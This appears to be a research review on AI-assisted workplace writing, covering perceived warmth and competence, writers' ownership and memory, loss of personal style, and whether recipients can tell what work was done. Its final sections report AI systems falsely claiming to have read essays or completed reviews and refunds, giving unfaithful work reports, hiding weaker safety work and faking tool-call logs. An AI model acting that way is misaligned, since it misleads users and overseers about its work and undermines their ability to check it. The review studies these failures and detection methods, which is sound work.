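Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label weakens both warm and cold impressions. An apology written with AI makes John seem less kind than one he wrote alone, and blame written with AI makes him seem less unkind. The effect on warm messages is well supported, since the drops for thanks and apologies are large and unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for cold messages is weaker, because John seemed only slightly warmer when a boast or an accusation carried the label, and each difference could easily be chance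 (p = 0.40 and 0.57, and 0.21 for blame in the first study). The studies do show that the label affects warm and cold messages differently. If people simply thought worse of anyone who used AI, the label should have made John seem colder in every case.

The pattern was different for competence. Participants who saw the label rated John less competent, at 4.09 instead of 4.70 on a seven-point scale, and the difference didn't clearly depend on the kind of message he had sent. When the researchers asked why he had used AI, the most common answer by far was that he needed help finding the right words. Very few participants saw his use of AI as a sign of bad character. A label may therefore count against the sender of a work update, where competence matters more than warmth.

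The participants who saw no label gave John full credit for an apology that ChatGPT had written, so their impression depended on what they believed about its origin. Still, readers sometimes notice a difference in the text itself. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), researchers passed two emotional social media posts from one AI to another about a hundred times. Readers found the results much less genuine than the originals, though a single rewrite would presumably have a smaller effect.

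Recipients may have trusted warm messages too much even before AI. In a study of 968 people, *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) found that differences in self-rated empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in how much empathy people's messages expressed. The study relied on self-ratings and on language models to score the messages, and a generally unsympathetic person can still regret a particular mistake. But if kind and unkind people were already writing similar apologies, AI has removed less information than recipients believe.

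### Does the blame move to the AI?

Khadpe and colleagues use their result to explain two findings from before ChatGPT. In 2019, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found that merely suspecting AI had written an Airbnb host's profile made people trust the host less. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect. A host's profile is a friendly greeting to strangers, so if it becomes weaker evidence of friendliness, trust in the host should fall.

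In 2020 Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung found that when a conversation went badly, recipients held the other person less responsible if they knew that AI had helped to write the messages. Hohenstein and Jung called the AI a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that this happens because a hostile message is weaker evidence of a hostile sender when AI helped to write it. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who wrote with AI also blamed it when communication failed, and felt less accountable themselves.

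This seems to conflict with the survey by Earp and colleagues, in which using AI to write a harmful blogpost didn't reduce the author's blame, but the two studies asked about different failures. A recipient can decide that a curt message doesn't show that its sender is unkind and still blame the sender for a false claim in it. The manager might forgive the engineer for the chatbot's cold tone, but not for saying "Tuesday". Since 2020, people may also have come to expect senders to check what a chatbot writes.

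### Do readers learn what the writer thinks?

These studies mostly measure what recipients conclude about a sender's character or ability. The manager has narrower questions, such as what the engineer meant by "cleanly" and whether he will make the switch on Friday. She could correctly judge him kind and competent and still get both answers wrong. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) warns that an AI assistant may adopt the more consequential reading of an ambiguous instruction without anyone noticing, but the argument is conceptual and includes no estimate of how often this happens.

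*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether readers learn what a writer thinks. In its main study, 1,501 people in the UK rated their agreement with political proposals from 0 to 100, listed their reasons, and wrote a paragraph giving their views. An AI model then wrote a paragraph from one of these three, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them.

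On a 100-point scale, the AI versions made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their views and 7.8 points more confident. The changes were larger when the model had received only a number or a list of reasons than when it had received the writer's own paragraph. The engineer's one-line prompt is more like the number or the list.

AI also made writers harder to tell apart. Those who seemed least confident in the paragraphs they wrote themselves gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained less than 3. A hesitant engineer and a confident one might therefore send their manager equally firm messages about Friday.

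In a follow-up study, 802 readers each had 20p to divide between themselves and the author of a paragraph. The author would receive three times whatever the reader gave and could return some of it. Readers gave about 1.6p more to authors who had used AI, and the difference was largest where AI had most changed how the author came across. The game measured how much readers trusted the authors, but not whether the authors deserved it. Like the manager, readers may have treated polished text as if it still proved what it used to. Employers on Freelancer.com were more sceptical, but they were hiring for real jobs, and many had read a lot of proposals.

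The main study also doesn't show that AI made readers' impressions less accurate. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of a writer's own paragraph with their impressions of the AI version, but didn't report which were closer to the writer's stated opinion. If someone who strongly supports a proposal writes a timid paragraph, a more forceful AI version could correct the impression. Writers preferred the AI version in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. The data may be enough to settle whether accuracy fell, since writers rated their own agreement and readers rated the position they thought the writer held.

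No experiment found for this report directly tests whether recipients of AI-written messages understand what the sender meant or can predict what the sender will do, though some may exist. The closest evidence on prediction is Galdin and Silbert's finding that tailored proposals stopped predicting good work. That finding concerns skill and effort on a job and doesn't show whether employers misunderstood what a worker had offered to do.

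A direct test could use ordinary project updates. Engineers would privately record what they had tested and how likely they thought they were to meet the deadline, then send an update in their own words or an AI draft. Their managers would say what they believed had been done and estimate the chance of meeting the deadline. The researchers would compare these answers with the engineers' records and with whether the engineers met the deadline. Managers might answer some questions more accurately from AI drafts, for example if the model prompted an engineer for a date he would otherwise have forgotten to mention.

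## Does AI drafting weaken the sender's hold on the message?

If the manager doubts the date in the engineer's message, she can ring him, but the call will help only if he knows what was in the message and can explain the reasons for it. Someone who wrote the message unaided usually can, whereas someone who sent an AI draft may never have formed the judgement it expresses, or may no longer remember which parts came from him.

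Van Nuenen and colleagues studied how workers describe this, using 1,250 interviews that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had released to the public. The interviewees were 1,000 people in a wide range of jobs, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists. An AI system interviewed each person for 10 to 15 minutes about how they used AI at work. The researchers distinguish five kinds of "opacity", by which they mean that colleagues can no longer tell from a piece of work how its producer was involved.

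| Kind of opacity | What colleagues can no longer tell | Share of interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Whether the style and attitude are the sender's own | 61.8% |
| Provenance | Whether the sender can explain and defend the content | 45.1% |
| Investment | How much effort the work took | 38.1% |
| Vulnerability | Whether the sender was unsure | 30.4% |
| Attention | Whether the sender was paying attention | 9.4% |

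The researchers had a language model, GPT-5.4, label every transcript. For each kind of opacity, the label was "clear" if the worker explicitly described the problem and "potential" if the worker only described a habit that could lead to it. The model also labeled whether the worker created the opacity, resisted it, or did both. For example, workers create voice opacity by sending AI drafts unedited and resist it by rewriting the drafts to sound like themselves.

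The percentages in the table include both clear and potential cases. Someone who mentioned using AI for emails but never said whether the emails still sounded like them counted as a potential case of voice opacity. Only 29% of the voice cases, or about 18% of all interviews, were clear. The 61.8% is therefore a fair estimate of how many of these workers use AI in ways that could hide their voice, but a poor estimate of how many mislead a colleague.

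### Workers guard their name more than their effort

Workers resisted voice or provenance opacity in 344 cases and created it in 464. They resisted the other three kinds (effort, uncertainty and attention) in only 50 cases and created them in 822. Van Nuenen and colleagues conclude that people defend what a text conveys about who they are but freely hide the labour behind it.

"Defend" is a little strong for voice, which workers obscured more often than they protected. Provenance was the only category they protected more often than they obscured, by 1.39 to 1. Scientists protected it nine times as often as they obscured it, while creative workers obscured it twice as often as they protected it. One scientist checked every reference because the AI invented quotations about half the time and expert reviewers would notice.

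Van Nuenen and colleagues suggest that people take care over the parts of their work that others can check. Readers may spot an odd style or a false citation, but no software can detect a lack of effort. A nursery teacher who used AI to write observations for parents deleted the dashes because they were "super obvious". A software developer finished a piece of work in 16 minutes, said nothing to the employer and took a long weekend, though the developers on the team were open with each other about their AI tools.

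The definitions may explain some of the contrast. Workers said things like "I turn to AI when I'm stuck", and only 11% of the vulnerability cases were clear. People looked things up privately before chatbots existed, and few would have called it hiding their uncertainty. The 93% figure for workers who created this kind of opacity probably includes a good deal of ordinary preparation.

Hidden uncertainty can still matter more to a recipient than hidden effort. A medical student told the interviewer that they asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, questions they were too nervous to ask a senior colleague, and used it to check a diagnosis and treatment plan before presenting. This may well have improved the presentation, but the senior doctor could no longer tell which parts the student was unsure of. The manager likewise doesn't mind how long the engineer spent on his update, but she would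 want to know if he had doubts about Friday.

One interviewee, the owner of a small handyman business, realised that the company's graphic designer was using AI and decided that she was hardly thinking about the projects herself. The owner now words each request as if prompting the model directly, imagining that the designer will paste it in, and remarked that they "ought to just skip the middleman". The designer may not know this. The owner could also be wrong, since the designer might be rejecting nine images for every one she sends. But someone who thinks of a colleague as a go-between stops asking what she thinks, so she gets no chance to show that the choices were hers.

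These findings rest on what workers told an AI interviewer about themselves, and the researchers could not observe what the workers sent or how colleagues read it. The interviewees came from crowdworking sites, and they may have admitted things to a machine that they would not tell a manager. Two people labelled 50 of the transcripts by hand and mostly agreed with GPT-5.4, except about provenance, where agreement was about 0.25 on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1. Both found provenance problems more often than the model did, so the 45.1% may be too low. The contrast between identity and labour is more secure, because it also appeared in both people's labels.

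### Does the text feel like the sender's own?

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is one's own, whether or not one legally owns it. In July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Draxler, Werner and colleagues tested whether people feel this about text from GPT-3 (*The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, 2023). Thirty participants each produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, made one by changing up to 30 words of an AI draft, picked one from three AI drafts, and used one AI draft unchanged. They then posted the cards on a website with an empty box for the author's name.

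Participants mostly felt that the AI-written postcards belonged to the AI. Yet for each type of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned the AI in the author box, and most signed their own names. Some considered the AI just a tool. One thought friends would be offended to learn that the sender couldn't be bothered to write.

The form seems to have caused much of this. In a second study, the website replaced the empty box with a menu of possible authors that included the AI, and 71 of the 96 participants selected the AI. An email program fills in the sender's name and offers no such menu. The engineer's name at the top of a message is therefore weak evidence that he feels the words are his.

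People feel more ownership of AI-written text when they write longer prompts. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) had 31 people produce short stories of 150 to 200 words with GPT-3.5. Participants rated their sense of ownership and responsibility, and their personal and emotional connection to the story, from 1 to 7. The average was 1.80 after a three-word prompt, 3.90 after a prompt of 50 to 100 words, and 4.57 when the prompt was as long as the story. Stories people wrote unaided averaged 6.29. A follow-up, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), again found that ownership rose with prompt length.

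The longest prompts saved little time or effort. They took 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 9.5 minutes for writing the whole story, and participants found them about as mentally demanding. The content of the prompts probably mattered, not their length. People used the extra words to add plot details, so the finished story had more of their own ideas in it. The engineer's vague request, "tell my manager the backup is fine and we're switching soon", has eleven words. His notes about Sunday's backup, the spare server and the finance department's agreement have fourteen, but they leave the model far less to invent.

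More recent work also found a loss of ownership with a better model and ordinary business writing. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), Zhang, Bu and Dhillon asked 176 people with degrees to write an email unaided, then a proposal and a cover letter with GPT-4o, in varying order. The model suggested one sentence at a time, and only when the writer asked. On the same kind of seven-point scale, ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter, although the AI supplied only about 30% of the words. Some of the drop may be due to the type of document rather than the AI, because every participant wrote the email alone and the other two with help, and a cover letter full of stock phrases may never feel very personal.

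Zhang and colleagues also adapted the suggestions to a sample of earlier writing for a random half of the participants. These participants felt 0.43 points more ownership than the others, even though they accepted slightly more AI text. So a writer can feel more like the author while contributing fewer of the words. If a chatbot learned the engineer's style, "restored cleanly" might feel like his own phrase, but he would be no better able to say how many warnings there were.

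Writers who use AI may also feel less responsible for the result. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) describes an experiment in which people wrote essays or stories and then said how willing they would be to take responsibility if the text were criticised for deception, plagiarism, discrimination or invading privacy. People whose text came partly from AI were generally less willing than those who wrote alone. In the survey by Earp and colleagues, however, people blamed the author of a harmful blogpost no less when the author had used AI. If both results hold in the workplace, an engineer may feel partly excused for the wrong date while his manager holds him fully responsible. The criticism in the 2024 experiment was hypothetical, though, and people might respond differently to a real complaint. Zhang and colleagues also asked about responsibility,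 but they averaged the answers with those to three other questions about ownership, so the combined score does not measure responsibility separately.

### Writers forget which ideas were theirs

A sender who can't defend an AI draft could still say which parts the AI supplied, if he remembers. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of memory in 184 people. Participants gathered ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, taking half from a chatbot and thinking of the rest themselves. They then turned each idea into a sentence, with the chatbot's help half of the time. About a week later, the researchers showed them the sentences and asked whether they had come up with each idea alone or with AI.

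| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 38% |

With only two possible answers, guessing would be right 50% of the time. People who had put the chatbot's idea into their own words were right less often, because they usually remembered the idea as their own. Their confidence in these cases averaged 80 out of 100 and was practically the same whether they were right or wrong.

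This complicates the common advice to use AI for ideas and do the writing oneself. If a chatbot proposes Friday and the engineer writes the sentence, he may sincerely tell his manager a week later that Friday was his own estimate. He might then defend the date more firmly without having better grounds for it. This probably happens less often at work than in the experiment, because participants produced 40 short solutions in one sitting, and an engineer is more likely to remember a message that sets the date for a major switch.

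Participants seldom forgot the work altogether. They recognised about 98% of the solutions they had produced alone and 88% of those that came entirely from the chatbot. A better-known 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, in which 54 people wrote essays, reported more serious forgetting. According to *PAUSE* (2026), those who used ChatGPT felt the least ownership and had trouble recalling what they had written. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticise the study for its small sample, inconsistent reporting and analyses that are difficult to reproduce, so the study adds little to the evidence from Zindulka and colleagues.

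When the manager rings, she needs the sender to explain and defend the message. Neither experiment measures whether senders can do that when AI wrote it, and the question remains largely untested. A person can forget that a chatbot suggested an argument and still explain it well, or remember every word of a draft and be unable to justify any of it.

### Does the message still sound like its sender?

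The manager has known the engineer for two years, so she can read things into his choice of words that a stranger would miss. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, measured how much of a person's style survives when AI rewrites a text. They trained software to recognise authors from their past writing, tested it on new texts by the same people, and then tested it again after an AI system had rewritten those texts. Their measure is the difference in accuracy:

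idiolect erasure rate = accuracy on the original texts − accuracy on the rewritten texts

AI rewriting can make it harder for software to identify an author by idiolect, a person's individual way of using a language. For emails by 20 employees of the energy company Enron, the software named the right author 71.3% of the time. After AI rewrote the emails for clarity and professionalism, accuracy fell to 18.8%, compared with 5% for guessing. For personal blogs, it fell from 81.5% to 15%. Telling the AI to keep the author's voice did not prevent most of the loss, but accuracy fell far less when the AI corrected only spelling and grammar.

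The software matched news reports to journalists almost as well after rewriting as before, because each journalist covered a particular subject and the rewriting didn't change it. Similarly, the manager knows who sent the email and what he works on, so she won't mistake him for somebody else. The more likely problem is that she will no longer notice that "cleanly" is a strange word for him to use about a restore with forty warnings. Malik and Awan didn't test whether people who know a writer well notice such things, and colleagues may do better or worse than software.

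Readers also infer from style how the sender sees their relationship. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Sakai, Shoda and colleagues asked 175 employees in Japan and the United States to email a boss in their native language to ask a favour, disagree or refuse a task. When writing alone, Japanese participants apologised and softened their requests more than Americans did. Everyone then wrote one email with a direct AI draft and another with a very deferential one. They could edit the drafts freely, but between 87% and 95% of the words they sent came from the AI.

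Americans who received the deferential draft used 4.9 more markers of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies and cautious requests, per 100 words than in their own emails. Japanese participants who received the direct draft used 3.7 fewer. Drafts that matched the local style changed participants' writing little. Sakai and colleagues conclude that a culturally mismatched draft has a stronger influence on the writer. A simpler explanation is that people kept nearly all of the draft, so those whose own style differed most from it ended up furthest from how they usually write. The researchers had also picked drafts that contrasted as sharply as possible. Under either explanation, an American boss who reads "I apologize for this selfish request" learns very little about how the employee feels.

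### When editing changes the claim

AI can change the opinion a text expresses as well as its style. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini as they liked. Those who had it write much of the essay rated the result as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without AI rated theirs, but they were just as satisfied. Their essays were 69% more likely to take no side. People who used the AI only for information or advice, or who ignored it, wrote essays much like those of the group without AI.

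Participants chose how much to rely on the AI, and people with no firm opinion about money may have been the most willing to let it write. A second part of the study avoids this problem. The researchers had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT was released, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The students made small changes in many directions, whereas the models made larger ones that pushed the essays the same way, towards a more positive view of the cars.

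Even when asked to correct only the grammar, a model could change an argument. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and deleted "perhaps". It kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, even though the new reason contradicts it. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but a sender who assumes a grammar check can't affect the content has no reason to look for them.

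### When AI says it better than the sender could

The losses described so far are relative to what the sender would have written alone. That text is usually a good record of what a fluent writer thinks, but it may not be for someone who has dyslexia or is writing in a second language. The experiments on ownership and memory provide little evidence about these people because they mostly excluded them. Draxler, Zindulka, Abdulhai and their respective colleagues recruited people whose main or native language was English. Joshi and Vogel's participants all rated their English as good, and Zhang and colleagues' participants had degrees and lived in English-speaking countries.

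Many people regularly have to write in a language they know only fairly well. *Sustaining Human Agency, Attending to Its Cost* (2025) studied 45 Chinese immigrants in the United States, who on average rated their English at 4.56 out of 7 but their experience of talking to native speakers at 5.47. A German engineer in a similar position might write, "We switch eventually on Friday." He means "possibly", because that is what the German word *eventuell* means, but his manager will think the switch is definite and long delayed. If he types the sentence in German and asks an AI to translate it, she will get "We may switch on Friday". Although the AI chose the English words, its translation is closer to what he meant than his own English sentence.

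If he instead gives a chatbot his English sentence and asks it to correct the grammar, it might return "We will finally switch on Friday". The mistake is then harder to see, and what he meant as a possibility looks even more like a promise. How well AI conveys his meaning depends on whether he can first express it in a form the model interprets correctly, which for him is German.

Some evidence suggests that weaker writers gain from AI. Van Nuenen and colleagues cite research on writing, professional work and customer service in which AI increased productivity most for less experienced and lower-performing workers. They add that these workers have the most reason to hide their use of AI, since others already doubt their abilities. Higher productivity doesn't guarantee that readers understand the writer better. More relevant here is the study by Röttger and colleagues, in which writers sometimes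 felt that the AI version reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. However, this was the writers' own judgment, and the study did not look separately at people who struggle to write.

Disabled people had help with writing long before chatbots. Draxler and colleagues note that word prediction began as an aid for people with motor or cognitive impairments, who could select a whole word instead of typing each letter. A person with dyslexia who dictates "restored Sunday's backup, no warnings" and lets software spell it has still expressed the whole thought. But if the software returns four polished paragraphs, the sender has to read them to find out what they claim, and that may be harder than writing the original line would have been.

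An AI rewrite leaves the writer less to decide than an AI definition does. *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (2026) reports a study of how 234 speakers of Spanish, German and Chinese handle new English slang. Some participants received an AI definition or explanation, some an AI rewrite, and others an ordinary dictionary or no help. Someone who reads a definition still has to choose whether the word fits, whereas a rewrite makes that choice and the writer can only accept or reject it. Doing so requires knowing the language well enough to judge.

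AI therefore helps with expression, rather than replacing thought, when the writer already had something to say and can recognise it in the result. The number of words that AI supplied is a poor guide. The German engineer's translation is entirely AI text, yet every claim in it is his. When the chatbot added "Tuesday" to his colleague's ordinary update, it changed only a word or two, but they expressed something nobody had thought. The distinction isn't always sharp, because people often find out what they think by drafting. Someone who asks for a first version, disagrees with half of it and rewrites it may end up with a clearer view than before.

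A text can also express someone well without feeling like theirs. In *Rewriting the Self*, 28 people, nearly all graduate students, read AI versions of their own accounts of a stressful experience. They felt that these versions were less their own and less true to who they were, but closer to who they wanted to be. A colleague who has written a furious reply might feel the same about a calmer AI draft and still prefer to be held to it.

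The people with most to gain from AI drafting may also find it hardest to keep their own thinking in the message. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research which found that students who had enjoyed writing tended to add their own thinking to AI text, while those who struggled were more likely to adopt it wholesale. But one worker in the Anthropic interviews, who had moved from manual labour into a job that involved writing reports, edited AI drafts closely. The worker removed filler, replaced any word that didn't sound natural, and sometimes added a grammatical mistake so that colleagues would know a human was involved. Removing filler and replacing words meant reading every sentence, and a person who has done that is much better able to answer questions about the report.

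## Can a recipient tell what work was actually done?

An engineer who edits AI drafts closely will catch a phrase he would never use, but "We tested the backup on Tuesday" looks normal whether or not anyone ran the test. The same is true of "I tested it", "we reviewed the contract" and "all comments were addressed", which also omits who addressed them. A model may add such a claim, or a detail like "Tuesday", only because messages about work usually contain one.

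These sentences are also unusually hard for recipients to check. A manager who reads in an email that a contract has a 90-day notice period can look up the clause. But if the email says that a colleague reviewed the contract, opening the document won't help her, because reading a contract leaves it unchanged. She could review it herself, but she relies on the colleague's report so that she doesn't have to.

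When an engineer tells a manager that a backup has been restored, the report can be unreliable in three ways. An AI agent may have claimed to restore the backup without doing so. The agent may have restored it, but the engineer passed on its report without checking the result. Or the restore may have been the engineer's own job, and a chatbot wrote his account of it from a one-line prompt. The manager would need different evidence to establish each of these.

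### When the model did not do what it reported

In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. Stone and Stojnić discuss this conversation in detail. ChatGPT invited her to send the essays, and when she asked how it would know which were strongest, it answered that it would read them "the same way an editor or agent would". She sent a link to an essay on Medium. ChatGPT did not retrieve the text, but it called the essay "a stunning piece" and praised its emotional clarity. The praise would have suited almost any personal essay, so it contained nothing she could identify as wrong.

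Guinzburg eventually asked ChatGPT whether it was actually reading the essays, and said she was surprised it hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram. "I am actually reading them—every word," it replied. It claimed that the Madonna line had stuck with it, along with a description of Instagram as "a collective adolescent breakdown". She had written no such description. Her question had supplied both topics, and the model made up the rest. She would have learned more by asking how the essay ended, because that question doesn't give away any of the answer. She could spot the invented line because she had written the essay, but someone who wanted a summary of another person's essay might well have believed it.

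When she objected, ChatGPT apologised and said it could usually read Medium posts but had been unable to retrieve an essay from Substack, a newsletter site. Stone and Stojnić point out that it hadn't read the Medium essays either. The confession was no more reliable than the original claim, because a model produces both in the same way and neither is a record of what it did.

AI agents can open files and run commands, and the software that runs them logs each step, so researchers can compare an agent's report with the log. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models long but feasible review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. The test was lenient, because a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single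 distinctive line of it. All the files together were also short enough for each model to process at once.

In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything. In another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and it disclosed the gap in only 19.6%. Claude Opus 5 misled the user in 59% of its incomplete reviews and GPT-5.6-luna in 96%. More capable models from the same company were no more likely to disclose a gap.

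Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers made the jobs demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so agents probably mislead users less often on short, routine tasks.

Agents also claim to have completed transactions that never happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared the closing messages of simulated customer-service agents with the company's database. One airline agent told a customer that it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it. Agents from eight model families claimed success in nearly half of the airline and retail tasks they failed, or about one in ten of all tasks in those areas. In telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer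 could check the result independently, agents claimed success in only 3% of failures. Independent checking may discourage false claims, though the telecoms tasks also differed in other ways.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports that agents had given developers on real software projects with the logs of their sessions. Of these, 162 reports (37%) contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or didn't support. The sessions, which developers had agreed to share, came from a collection described in *SWE-chat* (2026). In the collection's first release, 85% of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code, so the rate may not apply to other agents.

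In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions, including some from the same collection, for problems that developers had complained about. About 23% of the 16,118 problems involved an inaccurate report of the agent's own work. Between February 2025 and April 2026, problems of all kinds became rarer, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. Agents may therefore be improving faster at coding than at describing what they did. The researchers could count only the inaccurate reports that developers noticed and challenged.

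Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible, although they didn't test this. If the people or programs that grade a model reward a convincing summary without checking the work, the model can get the reward more easily by claiming to have finished than by finishing. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and began rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled users in 94% of their incomplete reviews. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it.

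### Why a study of code changes found a much lower rate

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code in a pull request, which combines the new code with a written description for reviewers. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents and found that only 1.7% had descriptions badly inconsistent with the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Among 432 descriptions that people had judged partly or wholly inconsistent, the most common fault, at 45%, was claiming a change the agent hadn't made.

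The figure is so far below 37% largely because the two studies measured different things. Gong and colleagues gave each pull request a score from 0 to 1:

score = 0.3 × length match + 0.4 × file match + 0.3 × task match

The length match compares the description's length with the amount of code changed, the file match checks whether the agent changed the kinds of file the description mentions, and the task match checks whether the wording suits the type of task. The researchers flagged overall scores below 0.61. If a description mentions new tests but the agent changed no test files, the file match can fall to 0, which keeps the overall score at or below 0.6, low enough to be flagged. But comparing a description with the code can't show whether the agent ran the tests, which is what a reader of "I tested it" wants to know. In a sample that people checked by hand, the score also caught only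 55% of the clear mismatches.

Maintainers accepted 28% of the flagged pull requests and 80% of the others, perhaps because they noticed the false descriptions or because the code was also unfinished. Either way, they could inspect the code, while a manager who reads "the backup restored cleanly" has nothing comparable to inspect.

### When the work was real but the sender did not check it

Many bad reports describe work that was only partly done. Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 claims that a developer had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the pull request the developer wanted to update hadn't changed. Another agent tested a plugin, an add-on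 to a larger program, with a stand-in for the service the plugin depended on. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

A third agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check that passed had tested the version running before the fix. If the developer had forwarded that phrase to a manager under his own name, a quick look at the log, which shows a successful check, would have seemed to support him. To find the mistake, someone would have had to compare the version number in the check with the version containing the fix.

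The agent's log can't show whether the developer made that comparison, and a record that he opened the results wouldn't prove that he understood them. The manager's best evidence is the developer's answer to a question the report leaves open, such as which version the check covered. If the developer has to ask the agent, he probably didn't look at the results himself. He might still have been right to trust the agent, but he added no judgement of his own to its report.

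Code reviewers say they now want more of this kind of evidence. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. For AI-written ones, 61% demanded more evidence before approving, and 44% would block approval if they still had doubts, compared with 19% for human-written ones. Unclear ownership would lead 29% to pause a review of AI-written code, and 15% to pause one of human-written code. These figures are self-reported, and busy reviewers may be less strict in practice.

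Checking late also takes time. In the cases Yang and colleagues followed, resolving a challenged claim took a median of three further messages from the developer and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent activity. The average time was 12.7 minutes because a few cases took much longer. Those developers could question the agent directly, whereas a manager who receives a forwarded report has to go through the developer.

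### When a model describes what people did

The original backup message described work by the engineer's own team, so no agent log exists for it. The manager could see from the chat history that he never mentioned Tuesday. She would then know where the date came from, but not when the test took place. The backup server's log could show that. If the message had said "I rang the supplier", a phone record might confirm the call, but she would need to ask the engineer or the supplier what they agreed.

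AI meeting notes extend this problem to a whole group, because they report what several people agreed to do. In interviews analysed by Van Nuenen and colleagues, a project lead at a software company described notes that left tasks unassigned although someone had taken them on, and that turned passing remarks into tasks. Suppose the engineer agrees in a meeting to book the server room, and someone else mentions that finance might like a rehearsal. The notes might list the booking without assigning it to anyone and list the rehearsal as a task for finance. On Friday the room has not been booked, and finance learns that it missed the deadline for a rehearsal it never agreed to organise.

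Such mistakes damage the record people would use to settle a dispute about who promised what. The project lead had also noticed that coworkers took less part in meetings when they expected AI notes, and that some didn't join at all. Van Nuenen and colleagues point out that fewer people can then correct the notes. Someone who missed the meeting may believe an invented task is real, and even those who attended may forget the real task. Anyone who doesn't object to the notes may also seem to have accepted the tasks in them.

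This is one person's account, so it doesn't show how often AI notes go wrong. Human note-takers also misattribute tasks. A recording, if there is one, can settle who said what. Otherwise, the people named in the notes can confirm or reject their tasks while they still remember the discussion, which is why the project lead checked the notes after meetings.

### When an agent's log is better than a colleague's word

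People also claim to have tested or read things when they haven't, and they often leave less evidence than an agent does. Smyth and colleagues could establish which files an agent had opened, but nobody could do the same for a lawyer who reviewed a printed contract. If an agent restores a backup and attaches the commands, their output and the time, the manager can check more of its report than of an engineer's "I tested it yesterday".

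Software can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that divides an agent's report into claims and compares each with the session log. In a test on 2,356 claims, it found 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims. People had labelled the claims, but Yang and colleagues warn that the human labels and the detector may share some errors.

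A confident tone can also mislead an AI checker. In Advani's study, models that judged whether an agent had succeeded scored at most 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because they treated confident closing messages as evidence of success. Those judges included older models such as GPT-4o, so current ones may do better.

A log is good evidence only if the agent can't alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into an incident where OpenAI agents hacked the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls, the entries that record an agent's actions.

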